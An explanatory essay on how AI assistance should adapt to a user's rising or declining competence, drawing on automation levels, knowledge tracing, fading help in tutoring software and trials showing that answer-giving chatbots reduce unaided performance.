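# How AI assistance should change as its user's competence rises or declines

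## Why the right amount of help changes over time

An AI assistant is software that does part or all of a person's task, from offering a hint to completing the job unasked. Many assistants now serve the same person for months or years, and people's abilities change over that time. Students learn, professionals get out of practice at work that software has taken over, and some people develop dementia as they age. Help that suits someone one year may be too much or too little a few years later. Researchers in education, aviation, medicine, rehabilitation and law have all encountered this problem, mostly without drawing on one another's work.

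Household bills are a convenient example because almost everyone has them and mistakes leave a record. Ellen, an invented person, is 58 when her husband dies. He had always handled the bills. In the first year she learns to pay them herself, including which come monthly, which come quarterly, and how much money the account needs on which date. She then hands most of the work to an assistant, which pays her bills for over a decade with little involvement from her. At 72 she begins to have trouble with her memory. Her ability to manage the bills alone has changed twice, although the task has hardly changed.

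Unassisted performance is how well a person does a task without help, and assisted performance is how well the person and the assistant do it together. The two can differ widely. *How Do Consumers Avoid Penalty Fees?* (Gathergood, Sakaguchi and colleagues, 2019) followed about 243,000 newly opened British credit cards through 2013 and 2014. Late-payment fees became rarer as the cards aged, falling from 6% of cards in the first month to 2.5% by the 23rd. The whole decline came from cardholders who switched to automatic payment, mostly soon after a fee, rather than from people learning to pay on time themselves. Fees for those who switched fell to almost nothing, while those who kept paying by hand after a first fee still had about a 20% chance of another in any given month.

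So performance with automatic payment became nearly perfect, but nobody measured how well the people who switched could still manage without it. The people who kept paying by hand are an imperfect guide, since they tended to live in poorer areas and differed in other ways. An early version of the paper described the result as a failure to learn. Gathergood and colleagues dropped that claim after the referees objected that setting up automatic payment is itself a form of learning. The objection was reasonable, because someone who arranges good help has learned something useful, even if they haven't learned to remember due dates.

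### Levels and stages of assistance

The usual way to describe how much a machine does is a ten-level scale of automation from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely operated underwater vehicles. The table paraphrases a later version from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), reprinted in *Automation in Aviation* (Gawron, 2019). The right-hand column applies the scale to Ellen's bills.

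| Level | What the computer does | Ellen's bills |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | She finds and pays every bill herself |
| 2 | Offers all the options | It lists every bill and every way to pay |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | It shows the three most urgent bills |
| 4 | Suggests one | It suggests paying the electricity bill today |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the person approves | It pays once she taps "yes" |
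| 6 | Acts unless the person vetoes in time | It pays tomorrow unless she objects tonight |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports | It pays and sends her a message |
| 8 | Acts, and reports only if asked | It pays, and she can look the payment up |
| 9 | Acts, and reports only if it so decides | It pays, and its own rules settle what she hears about |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | It pays, cancels and switches suppliers, and she cannot intervene |

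Designers of AI agents now tend to use shorter scales. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) defines five levels by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which grades the risk of agents that organisations build for themselves, adopts these levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones.

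A single number doesn't show which part of the job the machine does, so Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens split a task into four stages, each of which can have its own level of assistance. In Ellen's case, the first stage, gathering information, means collecting bills from her inbox. The second is analysing that information, for instance working out which payments recur and whether the account will cover them. A savings app from the lender Oportun does roughly this much. It identifies routine bills and helps members save towards them (PYMNTS, *Oportun Deploys AI to Help Consumers Save for Recurring Expenses*, 2026). The third stage is deciding, for instance which subscription to drop, and the fourth is acting, which here means cancelling it or sending the money. Rowan, an agent from the finance company Rocket Money, reaches the fourth stage. It texts customers when it spots a possible saving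 and then acts on it (PYMNTS, *This AI Agent Ends Subscriptions Without a Phone Call*, 2026). PYMNTS's *Consumer AI Agents Put the Subscription Economy on Notice* (2026) reports that consumer agents are gaining access to inboxes, browsers and payment accounts.

Automatic card payment shows why it matters which stages of a task are automated. It automates the payment but doesn't help the user decide how much to repay. Around 60% of the automatic payments in the British data were for the minimum amount due, and Gathergood and colleagues warn that people who set the minimum and stop paying attention may save on late fees but lose more in interest. The American missile-defence system THAAD does the opposite. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) describes it as highly automated in gathering information, analysing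 it and deciding what to do, with a human in control of the final action.

The choice of stage also affects how well people cope when the machine is wrong. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo report an experiment by Rovira and colleagues in which participants chose an enemy target in a simulated battle and a friendly unit to engage it. Some saw a list of possible pairings with facts such as distances. Others saw recommendations, given as a ranked list, a top three or a single best choice. Correct recommendations improved accuracy more than the plain facts did, but wrong recommendations reduced it sharply, and far more than wrong information did. The drop was larger when the aid was right 80% of the time than when it was right 60% of the time, presumably because people had less reason to check a more reliable aid. Parasuraman and his co-authors suggest that participants who had only information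 kept weighing the options themselves. The experiment tested reliance at the moment of decision and does not show that anyone lost a skill, but Ellen also stops practising how to weigh options when an assistant starts to decide for her.

### Learning, deskilling and cognitive decline

Ellen's first year is an example of learning. The best measurements of how quickly people learn to manage payments come from *Learning in the Credit Card Market* (Agarwal, Driscoll and colleagues, 2013), which analysed about 128,000 American card accounts from 2002 to 2004. In a typical month, about 27% of new accounts incurred a late fee, compared with 19% after one year and 7% after four. People who had paid a late fee the month before were 40% less likely than average to pay another. That effect faded by 10 to 20% a month, so half of it was gone in three to seven months.

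Agarwal and colleagues stress that these are correlations, since they could not observe what cardholders knew or paid attention to. The correlations also seem to conflict with the British finding that people who pay by hand do not improve. Gathergood and colleagues point out that the American data predate the spread of automatic payment in the United States, and suggest that the kind of people who once learned to remember their payments may now automate them. If so, both studies can be right, and what people learn depends on the help available to them.

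Over years of using the assistant, Ellen risks deskilling, which means losing a skill because a tool now does the work that kept it in practice. Some skills fade faster than others. The American forgetting rate applies to vigilance about due dates, which is probably among the first skills to fade; Ellen would still understand what a bill is long after that. In the card data, a new fee restored vigilance, but automatic payment removes the fees and therefore the reminder. Skills within one job can also fade unevenly. Gawron cites a simulator study of 16 airline pilots by Casner and colleagues, in which scanning the instruments and flying by hand held up after long use of automation, while the thinking parts of the job, such as navigating without the flight computer, declined. Deskilling is usually reversible, and people tend to relearn a skill faster than they first learned it, though they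 have to do the work again.

Cognitive decline is a loss of memory, reasoning or attention through ageing or illness that practice alone does not restore. Alzheimer's disease typically advances over years, with better and worse days. A stroke can remove an ability suddenly. Some memory trouble has a treatable cause, such as depression, a thyroid disorder or the side effects of a drug, so it would be a mistake to assume a decline is permanent before a doctor has investigated it.

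Momentary overload is different from all three. If Ellen misses two bills in the week her roof leaks, she is busier than usual, and her performance will recover once the roof is fixed. An assistant can reasonably do more that week and go back to normal the next. Much of the research on adaptive automation, which adjusts its level of assistance during use, deals with this kind of temporary change in workload, over minutes. A system built for such short changes may not assess changes over years well, and one that looks only at a single bad week may mistake temporary overload for dementia.

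### How help hides competence

An assistant can miss a large decline in its user's ability because its own help hides the decline. Suppose that Ellen, on her own, would once have paid 80 bills in 100 correctly and on time, but would now pay only 50. With the assistant, the figure falls only from 97 to 94, so she, her bank and the assistant see a drop of three points when her ability has dropped by 30. The assistant used to prevent 17 of the 20 failures she would have had alone, and it now prevents 44 of 50. This slightly larger share could happen if most of the new failures are forgotten due dates, which software catches easily.

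That small drop is also hard to tell from chance. If Ellen has ten bills a month, the assisted records would contain on average about one failure every three months before her decline and slightly more than one every two months after it. More than half of the months after her decline would contain no failure. Over a full year, she would average three or four failures before the decline and about seven after it, but chance could easily produce six in a year before the decline. With the help switched off, she would average two failures a month before the decline and five after it.

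The natural remedy is an unassisted check, a trial that measures how well the user performs without help. The assistant could run one on Ellen's bills without making any payment late. It would stay silent until the day before a bill is due, count the bill as missed if she has done nothing, and then pay it. In a separate paper on ageing and household finance, Agarwal, Driscoll and colleagues include financial driving licences among the policy measures they discuss, and a licence that involved a test would be a check of this sort. However, people may find checks insulting, one bad day can distort a short test, and a score of 50% measures the size of the fall but doesn't identify its cause.

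### Too much help and too little

When an assistant does too little, the person has problems it could have prevented, and these tend to show up quickly. In the British data, a late payment cost £12. At the 20% monthly rate, that means a fee about every five months, which is bearable. But the first fee also came with a rise of about two percentage points in the card's interest rate and a much higher chance of a cut in its credit limit. For someone with dementia the problems may be worse, such as an insurance policy that lapses without anyone noticing.

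Too much help does less harm at first. But a learner who gets too much never acquires the skill, and an experienced user loses it. Someone in the early stages of dementia may give up abilities, and a say in their own affairs, that they could have kept for years. Some of the harm appears only when the assistant fails. Gawron cites an experiment by Endsley and Kiris in which people who had been working by hand before the automation failed gave the highest share of correct responses, and people who had been using full automation gave the lowest. Asking the user to approve each step is a weak safeguard if approval becomes a reflex. Feng and colleagues list meaningless approvals among the unsolved problems of their fourth level, where the user is an approver.

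Whether too much help or too little is the greater danger depends on why the user's performance fell. Suppose Ellen is 66 and healthy but has not looked at a bill in years, and a check shows that her unassisted success has fallen from 80% to 50%. If she wants the skill back, the assistant should do less. It could move from level 7 to level 4, where it suggests payments and she makes them, and then make fewer suggestions as she improves. Tutoring software that estimates from each answer what a student knows works in much the same way. Now suppose the same fall comes at 72, from Alzheimer's disease. Reducing the help would lead to unpaid bills and distress, and probably would not bring the skill back. Here the assistant should do more, at least at the stage of acting. It need not take over every stage, since Ellen may still be able to say which charity she wants to support even if she can't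 remember to send the money.

If the assistant treats illness as lack of practice, missed bills soon reveal the mistake. The opposite mistake is harder to discover. If the assistant treats lack of practice as illness and takes over completely, Ellen practises even less. She is then at 40% instead of 50% at the next check, which looks like confirmation that she is ill. A period of supported practice can help distinguish the two cases, because a healthy person should recover much of the lost skill. The result can still be ambiguous, because people with early dementia can learn some routines, and at 72 Ellen may well have both problems.

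A healthy Ellen may also not want the skill back. Many people have given up long division without regret, and she might reasonably do the same with paying bills if she has a reliable assistant and a daughter who could step in. A fall to 50% would then be a reason to check that this backup is in place rather than to make her practise. The choice is hers as long as she has mental capacity, which in law means the ability to make a particular decision at the time it has to be made. A low score at paying bills is not enough to determine whether she has that capacity.

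## Tutoring software that withdraws help as the student learns

Designers of tutoring software face the easier half of Ellen's problem, because their users normally get better. A typical program sets a problem, checks each step the student takes and offers hints. Many programs also help less as the student improves, which educators call fading. The aim is for students to perform well without help, because a student who can solve problems only with hints has not learned what the course set out to teach. To fade help sensibly, a designer has to know how much help suits a given state of knowledge and how to estimate that state from the student's answers.

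### How much help a learner needs

The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky used the term "zone of proximal development" for the tasks that a learner cannot yet do alone but can do with help. Learners gain little from easier tasks and cannot do harder ones even with help. The zone moves as the learner improves, so the learner should get less help with a given task over time. VanLehn et al. (2007) describe an early experiment on this by Wood and Middleton, in which tutors taught young children to assemble a puzzle. The children learned most from tutors who gave them just enough information to move forward. Three tutors mostly showed the child the whole assembly and then asked the child to repeat it, which Wood and Middleton called "disastrous".

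How much help is just enough is hard to judge in advance, a difficulty that Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven, who study tutoring software, named the assistance dilemma. Students flounder and waste time if they get too little help, but with too much they may stop paying attention or fail to form lasting memories of ideas they never had to produce themselves. LearnLab's *Assistance dilemma*, a page from the learning-science centre where both worked, treats the dilemma as central to the long debate between supporters of direct instruction and supporters of discovery learning. It argues that the best level of assistance depends on the goal of the lesson and on what the student already knows, and so proposes to settle the matter by measurement.

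Guidance that helps beginners can hinder people who already know the material, which Slava Kalyuga and colleagues called the expertise reversal effect. The newest meta-analysis, by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod (2025), combined 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants. According to a summary in Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn’t Fit All*, learners with little prior knowledge did 0.505 standard deviations better with high support than with low support, while learners with a lot of prior knowledge did 0.428 standard deviations worse. If scores follow a bell curve, the average beginner with high support would outscore about 69% of beginners with low support, and the average advanced learner with low support would outscore about 67% of those with high support.

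The usual explanation for why guidance helps beginners is that it reduces the load on their working memory, which new material easily fills. Advanced learners have working memory to spare, and detailed guidance may leave them bored and less in control of their own work. The effect was strongest in higher education and weaker in languages and the humanities, and there were few studies of primary schools. These averages show the direction in which help should change but not when, because prior knowledge is a matter of degree and the studies had to sort people into groups. To decide when to change its help, a tutor needs an estimate of each student's knowledge.

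### Estimating knowledge from right and wrong answers

The classic method is Bayesian knowledge tracing. Corbett and Anderson (1992), in *Knowledge Tracing in the ACT Programming Tutor*, described an early version, and tutoring systems still use the method, as *Identifiability of a dissipative knowledge-dynamics model* (2026) notes. Corbett and Anderson's tutor taught the programming language Lisp. It broke the work into several hundred small rules and kept, for each student and each rule, an estimate of the probability that the student had learned it. The estimate depends on four probabilities:

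- **Prior knowledge:** the student knows the skill before the first exercise.
- **Learning:** a student who does not know the skill learns it from one exercise.
- **Slip:** a student who knows the skill gets the answer wrong anyway.
- **Guess:** a student who does not know the skill gets the answer right anyway.

Suppose that for adding fractions these are 0.3, 0.15, 0.1 and 0.2. Of 100 students about whom the tutor has no other information, 30 will know the skill, and 27 of those will get the first question right while three slip. Of the 70 who don't know it, 14 will guess right. So 27 of the 41 right answers come from students who know the skill, and a right answer raises the estimate from 0.30 to 27/41, or about 0.66. The student may also have learned the skill from the exercise, so the tutor adds 15% of the remaining 0.34, which brings the estimate to 0.71.

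In general, if *p* is the current estimate, the tutor calculates:

- after a right answer: *p* × (1 − slip) / [*p* × (1 − slip) + (1 − *p*) × guess]
- after a wrong answer: *p* × slip / [*p* × slip + (1 − *p*) × (1 − guess)]
- then, in both cases, with *q* as the result: *q* + (1 − *q*) × learning

If the same student gets the second question wrong and the third right, the estimate moves as follows.

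| Answer | Estimate before | After the answer | After the learning step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Right | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| 2. Wrong | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| 3. Right | 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.75 |

Corbett and Anderson's tutor kept setting exercises on a rule until the estimate reached 0.95, which counted as mastery. The student in the table needs two more right answers to reach that level, because the first brings the estimate only to 0.94. Without the mistake, three right answers in a row would have been enough.

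Van de Sande (2013), in *Properties of the Bayesian Knowledge Tracing Model*, showed that if the slip and guess probabilities add up to more than 1, the estimate falls after a right answer and rises after a wrong one. He also found that an endless run of mistakes does not bring the estimate to zero, because the model allows for some learning at every attempt. With the numbers above, the estimate settles at about 0.17.

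Corbett and Anderson tested their estimates on 25 students in a first programming course, who did 40 required exercises and between 1 and 49 extra ones. Across 203 steps in the required exercises, predicted and actual accuracy had a correlation of 0.71. But students who needed more exercises did worse on the quiz (a correlation of −0.44), which should not have happened if everyone had reached the same mastery. One likely reason is that the tutor used the same four probabilities for everybody, so it would overestimate slower learners and stop their practice too early. The quiz also used a different coding environment, and some students may have prepared harder for it.

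A tutor that gave full credit for a right answer after a hint would overestimate what the student can do alone. Ostrow, Donnelly and Heffernan's *Optimizing Partial Credit Algorithms to Predict Student Performance* reports that most systems score only whether the first attempt at a problem is right, and a common rule treats a request for a hint as a wrong answer. In effect, each problem first tests what the student can do without help. If the student in the table had asked for a hint on the third question, this rule would have lowered the estimate to 0.20 instead of raising it to 0.75.

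That is harsh on a student who knew the answer and only wanted to check it. Ostrow and colleagues compared 441 schemes for giving partial credit instead. The tutor in *Enhancing a Student Productivity Model for Adaptive Problem-Solving Assistance* (2022) halves the credit for a step that a student completes with a hint. The paper bases this on earlier work, which estimated that students were about half as likely to already know a concept if they had received help.

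### Why the standard model misses decline

Corbett and Anderson assumed that a student could move from not knowing a rule to knowing it, but never back. That is a reasonable simplification for a few weeks of practice, but over longer periods it makes the model very slow to detect a loss of skill. Wrong answers do lower the estimate, as the table shows. But in the model, a wrong answer is either a slip or a sign that the student never learned the skill, and every earlier right answer, however old, is evidence against the second explanation.

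Suppose a student with the same four probabilities answers ten questions in a row correctly before the summer holiday and has forgotten the skill by autumn. The estimate is still 0.99 after six wrong answers in a row, and falls below the mastery threshold only after the seventh. If the student had first given twenty right answers, it would take sixteen wrong ones. Khajah, Lindsey and Mozer (2016) go further in *How Deep is Knowledge Tracing?*, writing that even a long run of failures cannot change the estimate once the model has classed the skill as known. By van de Sande's equations this is true only when the estimate is exactly 1, but a long record of success has nearly the same effect. If such a model tracked how well Ellen pays her bills, her first year of paying them herself would keep the estimate high well into her seventies.

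The remedy is to add a fifth probability, that a student who knows the skill forgets it between one question and the next. If this probability is 0.02, ten right answers bring the estimate to about 0.98, and further right answers hardly raise it, because the student may have forgotten the skill since the last question. Three wrong answers in a row now outweigh the earlier right ones, lowering the estimate to 0.84, then 0.48, then 0.24.

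Models of forgetting can also account for time away from a skill. Khajah and colleagues treat each question on a different skill as another chance to forget this one. *A Survey of Knowledge Tracing* (2021) describes a version with separate forgetting rates for the same day and for a new day, and another in which knowledge decays exponentially and forgetting becomes more likely after 30 days without practice. If the 2% chance applied to each day of a 60-day holiday, an estimate of 0.98 would fall to about 0.29. That would only be a forecast from an average rate, so the tutor should ask a few questions before restoring all the help.

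Versions with forgetting are now widely used, according to *Representation Learning of Auxiliary Concepts for Improved Student Modeling and Exercise Recommendation* (2025), which relies on the extension throughout. Khajah and colleagues found that accounting for forgetting, related skills and differences in ability let the old method predict answers as well as a neural network with roughly 250,000 adjustable parameters.

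A model can predict well even when its forgetting rate is wrong, though. *Identifiability of a dissipative knowledge-dynamics model* points out that researchers usually add decay terms to improve the fit and seldom test whether the data can determine the rate. In the paper's own model, the rate could be recovered exactly from specially designed inputs but not from ordinary observational records.

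The forgetting rate also does not identify a cause. Khajah and colleagues added it partly to capture passing changes such as distraction, since a student whose mind wandered on the last question will probably do badly on the next. A low estimate may therefore reflect boredom, a long holiday or an illness. A school tutor can often ignore the difference, because more practice is a reasonable response to most poor results, but for Ellen at 72 the right response depends on the cause.

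### Fading worked examples

Estimates of this kind can control how much of a problem the software solves. A worked example is a solved problem that the student studies and explains. As the student improves, the tutor leaves more steps blank. Salden, Aleven and colleagues (2008), in *Worked Examples and Tutored Problem Solving*, compared three versions of a geometry tutor. One had no worked examples but still gave feedback and hints. Another removed the worked steps on the same schedule for everyone. The third, adaptive version removed them according to each student's progress.

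In all three versions, students had to name the theorem behind each step. The adaptive version used knowledge tracing on these explanations to estimate how well the student understood each theorem. When the estimate reached 0.7, the tutor stopped filling in steps that used that theorem. If later mistakes lowered the estimate below 0.5, the tutor filled in those steps again until the estimate returned to 0.7.

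A tutor applying these thresholds to the student in the table would withdraw the worked steps after the first answer, restore them after the second and withdraw them again after the third. The gap between the thresholds makes the help more stable once a student is doing well. Two right answers in a row would raise the estimate to 0.93, and a mistake would then lower it only to 0.68, which is still too high to bring the help back. Designers of long-term assistants could use the same gap to let help return, but not after every error.

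Salden and colleagues first tried the three versions on 57 German students in a laboratory. The problems covered four theorems about angles, and the adaptive version differed from the fixed schedule only in the last five of the eleven problems. The students then took a test, without help, that asked them to apply what they had learned to new kinds of problem. The adaptive group averaged 0.52 and the other two groups 0.41 each. The gain from this fairly small difference in the timing of help was still there a week later, when the scores were 0.49 and 0.38.

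A three-week trial in a vocational school near Pittsburgh gave weaker results. The groups did not differ on the test right after the course. On another test three weeks later, the adaptive group averaged 12.8 points and the others 8.7. The difference among the three groups was not statistically significant, but a planned comparison of the adaptive group with the other two combined was. Only 20 of the 51 students took all three tests, so these figures deserve less weight than the laboratory ones.

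### Students who click through the hints

Fading can fail if students can bring the help back whenever they like. Most hint systems start with a general clue, give more specific ones, and end by stating the answer. Some students click through the hints too fast to read them, then copy the answer from the last one. LearnLab's *Help abuse* cites a 2006 study by Aleven and colleagues in which students misused the hints on 36% of their actions in one unit of a geometry tutor. The figure drops to 14% if a burst of rapid requests counts as one action.

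Researchers call this gaming the system, a term that also covers rapid guessing. *Understanding Gaming the System by Analyzing Self-Regulated Learning in Think-Aloud Protocols* (Zhang, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier studies have repeatedly linked gaming to lower grades and less learning. The design of the software seems to matter more than students' own traits. In one study the paper cites, features such as abstract hints and badly designed toolbars accounted for up to 56% of the variation in gaming, more than five times the share explained by traits such as interest in mathematics.

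Zhang and colleagues also asked ten university students to think aloud while they used a chemistry tutor, and divided the records into 117 short clips, a third of which contained gaming. In those clips the students often talked at greater length, and they were more likely to be taking in information or noticing errors, but less likely to be planning. They seem to have been reacting to the tutor's feedback instead of working out their own approach. With only ten students this is tentative, but it may help to explain why messages that discourage gaming have reduced it, while adding game-like features to the software has had limited success.

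The final hint can itself be useful. *Student Log-Data from a Randomized Evaluation of Educational Technology* (2018) describes an earlier analysis of how hint requests in a tutor affected students' later performance. The average effect was negative for the first two hints on a problem and positive for the last. The analysis adjusted for differences between students but did not assign hints at random, so students who ask for early hints may differ in ways it missed. Still, the result is plausible, because a student who studies the final hint has in effect received a worked example.

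Scoring a hint request as a wrong answer gives some protection against students clicking through the hints to get the solution. Students who do this get no credit towards mastery, so the tutor sets them more exercises. A general chatbot that gives a full solution at the first request usually has no such safeguard.

### Tutors with language models

Recent tutoring software can draw on much more than right and wrong answers. Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, built such a tutor for a five-month Python course at ten high schools in Taipei. Students' code rarely runs correctly the first time, so standard knowledge tracing would have counted nearly every first attempt as wrong and recorded no student as reaching mastery.

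The system estimates each student's initial performance and learning speed, and the level they could reach after doing every available exercise. It keeps a range of possible values for each and reweights them as evidence comes in. Some of the evidence comes from a language model, which estimates how many serious attempts a problem took and whether the student used the chatbot to understand the problem or only to get the answer. The system then simulates many possible sequences of exercises, picks the one with the best predicted result, and sets the next problem at one of four difficulty levels.

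Chung and colleagues randomly assigned students either to this system or to a fixed sequence that ran from easy to hard. Both groups had the same lessons and the same chatbot, which had instructions to hold back answers until a student had made a real effort. Students took the final exam on paper, without digital devices. Among the 770 students analyzed, the adaptive group scored 0.15 standard deviations higher, which means its average student would outscore about 56% of the other group. Chung and colleagues equate this difference with six to nine months of schooling, based on estimates of how much students in high-performing countries learn in a year.

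Only beginners seem to have benefited. They gained 0.215 standard deviations, while students with some Python experience gained 0.008. Students in the adaptive group completed about as many problems as those in the comparison group, but spent more time and made more attempts. This extra work statistically accounted for nearly all of the gain, though Chung and colleagues caution that it may not have been the cause. The experiment varied the difficulty of the problems but not the chatbot's rules for giving help. It is therefore good evidence for matching tasks to an estimate of the student's knowledge, but only indirect evidence for fading help.

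A simpler diagnosis can also work well. In *StudentBench* (2026), AI tutors prepared students for the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate school. The tutors used two prompts, one for planning lessons and one for teaching them. They based their plans on each student's mistakes on a practice test and did not see the questions on the final test. Their students improved as much as students whose human tutors had the same information.

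There is less evidence on advanced learners. Johnson (2025), in *Advancing Expertise Development Through Adaptive Human-AI Training*, combined 12 studies of adaptive training in fields such as aviation, medicine and defence. The average benefit was 0.72 standard deviations for novices, 0.45 for intermediate learners and 0.32 for advanced ones. Johnson attributes this decline to systems that track surface performance, such as accuracy and speed, but not how experts choose a strategy. Most of the studies did not follow learners beyond their first training sessions, so they could not show whether the skills lasted after training.

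## Chatbots that give learners the answer

Unlike most tutoring software, a general chatbot will normally give a complete solution to anyone who asks. Psychologists use the term cognitive offloading for handing mental work to an external aid, such as a shopping list or a calculator. Offloading is often sensible, but it becomes a problem when the task was meant to give practice in the work being handed over. A student who asks for the answer may do none of the working that they would still have to do after asking only how to start. Researchers have run several randomized experiments on how this affects unassisted performance.

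### Taking the chatbot away

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that gave students at a large Turkish high school two chatbots based on GPT-4. *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (Dolan, 2026) describes the procedure. Nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classes had four 90-minute mathematics sessions in the autumn of 2023. In each session, a teacher explained a topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam on similar problems without laptops, books or notes. During practice, some classes had an unrestricted chatbot that resembled ChatGPT, some had a chatbot limited to hints, and the rest used only their textbooks and notes.

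Practice scores were 48% higher with the unrestricted chatbot than with textbooks, and 127% higher with the hint chatbot. Compared with the textbook group, students who had practised with the unrestricted chatbot scored 17% lower on the exam, and those who had used the hint chatbot scored about the same. These percentages look large partly because the problems were hard, so scores were low. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (Christensen and Donohue, 2024), a student project that simulated the trial, quotes the original estimates. The textbook group averaged about 32 points out of 100 on the exam. The unrestricted chatbot lowered this by 5.4 points and the hint chatbot by 0.4, although the hint chatbot had raised practice scores by 36 points.

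Most students with the unrestricted chatbot asked for the answer, and the chatbot got it right only 51% of the time. They may have done badly on the exam because they skipped the practice or because they copied faulty methods. The hint chatbot both withheld answers and had the correct solutions in its instructions, so the trial cannot separate these explanations. Students also misjudged the effect. Those with the unrestricted chatbot thought they had learned as much as the textbook group, and those with the hint chatbot thought they had done better.

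Faulty answers are a less likely explanation in a trial from the AI company Anthropic. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. More than half had at least seven years' experience. Each had up to 35 minutes for two Trio tasks, and a random half could consult an assistant that was able to produce correct code for both. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI. The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on average. It was not significantly faster on the tasks, although four of the 26 people without the assistant ran out of time on the second. The gap in quiz scores was widest on questions about finding errors in code. People without the assistant had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them on their own.

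Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings of how people used the assistant. Four participants had it write all their code. They finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39% on the quiz. Four others repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code. They took 31 minutes and scored 24%. Seven asked only about concepts, and they took 22 minutes and scored 65%. Two had the assistant write the code and then asked it questions about the result, and they averaged 86%. The groups are small and people chose their own approach, so the scores may reflect differences between the participants. But the result for the last two participants fits the finding from tutoring software that a student can learn from a final hint by studying it as a worked example.

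*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three shorter experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. In the first experiment, participants worked on 15 fraction problems, and one group had an assistant based on GPT-5 for the first 12. The assistant already had each solution, so participants could get the answer just by typing "answer?". They then lost access to the assistant without warning. On the last three problems, this group got 57% right, compared with 74% for people who had worked alone throughout.

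That 17-point gap is probably overstated. Liu and colleagues had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, which removed weak participants who worked alone but not those who got their answers from the AI. In the second experiment they screened people with a pretest instead, and the gap shrank to six points (71% against 77%). In the third experiment, which used reading comprehension, the gap was 13 points (76% against 89%).

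People who had used the AI also skipped more of the final problems than people who had worked alone, which Liu and colleagues interpret as a loss of persistence. The rates were 20% against 11% in the first experiment and 8% against 1% in the reading task, but 10% against 7% in the second fraction experiment, which could be chance. Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so that working alone feels harder than before. A simpler explanation for part of the results is that the people who worked alone had just practised on 11 or 12 similar problems, and many of the others had not. Participants also lost no money by skipping, since their pay did not depend on their answers.

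In the second experiment, 61% of the people with AI said they had used it mainly to get answers. This group solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for people who said they had asked for hints or clarification and 89% for those who said they had not used the AI. The groups had done about equally well on the pretest, but it had only three easy questions, so they may still have differed in skill or motivation. Researchers would have to change how people ask to find out whether asking for fewer answers helps.

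### Feedback on how learners use help

Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, tried to do this without restricting the AI. They randomly divided 704 British adults into five groups. Everyone practised on ten fraction problems, then took a six-problem test without AI. One group practised without AI. The other four had an assistant that explained the method by default and gave the full answer whenever, but only when, someone explicitly asked for it.

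Two of these four groups received feedback on how they used help. After each problem, a language model read the chat and wrote the learner a short note. The note described what the learner had asked for, explained what this meant for their practice, and raised something for them to think about. It might point out that the assistant had produced the working, so the learner had practised reading a solution rather than finding one. A bar below the note showed how the work on that problem had been divided, from "All with you" to "Mostly the assistant". The model had strict instructions not to give advice, praise or blame, because Maier and colleagues wanted to see what people would choose once they knew how they had been working, rather than whether they would follow advice.

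In two groups, one of which also got the feedback, a correct answer earned 10 points if the learner had worked alone or asked only for guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result and 1 if they had asked for the full answer. In the other groups, every correct answer earned 10 points. The points had no monetary value.

| Group | Practice problems on which learners asked for the full answer | Correct in practice | Correct on the test without AI |
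|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 68% | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 77% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 13% | 79% | 67% |
| AI with points | 15% | 74% | 58% |
| AI with both | 10% | 78% | 64% |

Feedback reduced requests for full answers (odds ratio 0.47), which would lower a 50% chance of asking for the answer to about 32%. It also improved test performance (odds ratio 1.51), which would raise a 60% chance of solving a problem to about 69%. The averages in the table changed less, by five or six points on the test, because the odds ratios estimate the change for a given learner, and learners differed so much that averaging over them shrinks the effect. Most people with the assistant never asked for a full answer.

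The evidence for both effects is fairly weak. Both were statistically significant in the one-sided tests that Maier and colleagues had registered in advance, which check for a change only in the predicted direction. They would have narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance in the more common two-sided test. The 95% confidence interval for the improvement on the test runs from 0.98 to 2.33, which just includes 1, the value for no effect.

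Learners who had AI with feedback scored 67% on the test and those who practised without AI scored 65%, a difference that could easily be chance. The experiment therefore gives no good evidence that an assistant with feedback teaches fractions better than practising alone. There was also little harm for the feedback to undo, since learners who had AI without feedback scored 62%, which was not significantly worse than practising alone.

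Maier and colleagues think the assistant did less harm than in earlier experiments because people had to ask explicitly for a full answer. Only 39% of the AI-only group ever asked for one. Participants also knew from the start that a test without AI would follow, whereas Liu and colleagues took the assistant away without warning. Either difference could have encouraged people to practise.

The feedback seems to have worked mainly by making learners less likely to ask for full answers on consecutive problems. About the same share of learners asked for at least one full answer with feedback (38%) as without it. But after asking for one, learners with feedback asked again on the next problem 56% of the time, compared with 70% without it.

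It is less clear why. People who received the notes were no better at predicting their test scores or telling their right answers from their wrong ones, although the notes should have helped them judge their own understanding. Perhaps they felt watched, since even a carefully neutral note may seem like a reproach when it appears after every problem.

The points system had no detectable effect on requests for full answers or on test results. It did make learners use the assistant less overall, even though they lost no points for asking for guidance. The points may have made any use of the assistant feel like a loss, without helping learners see which kinds of help were useful.

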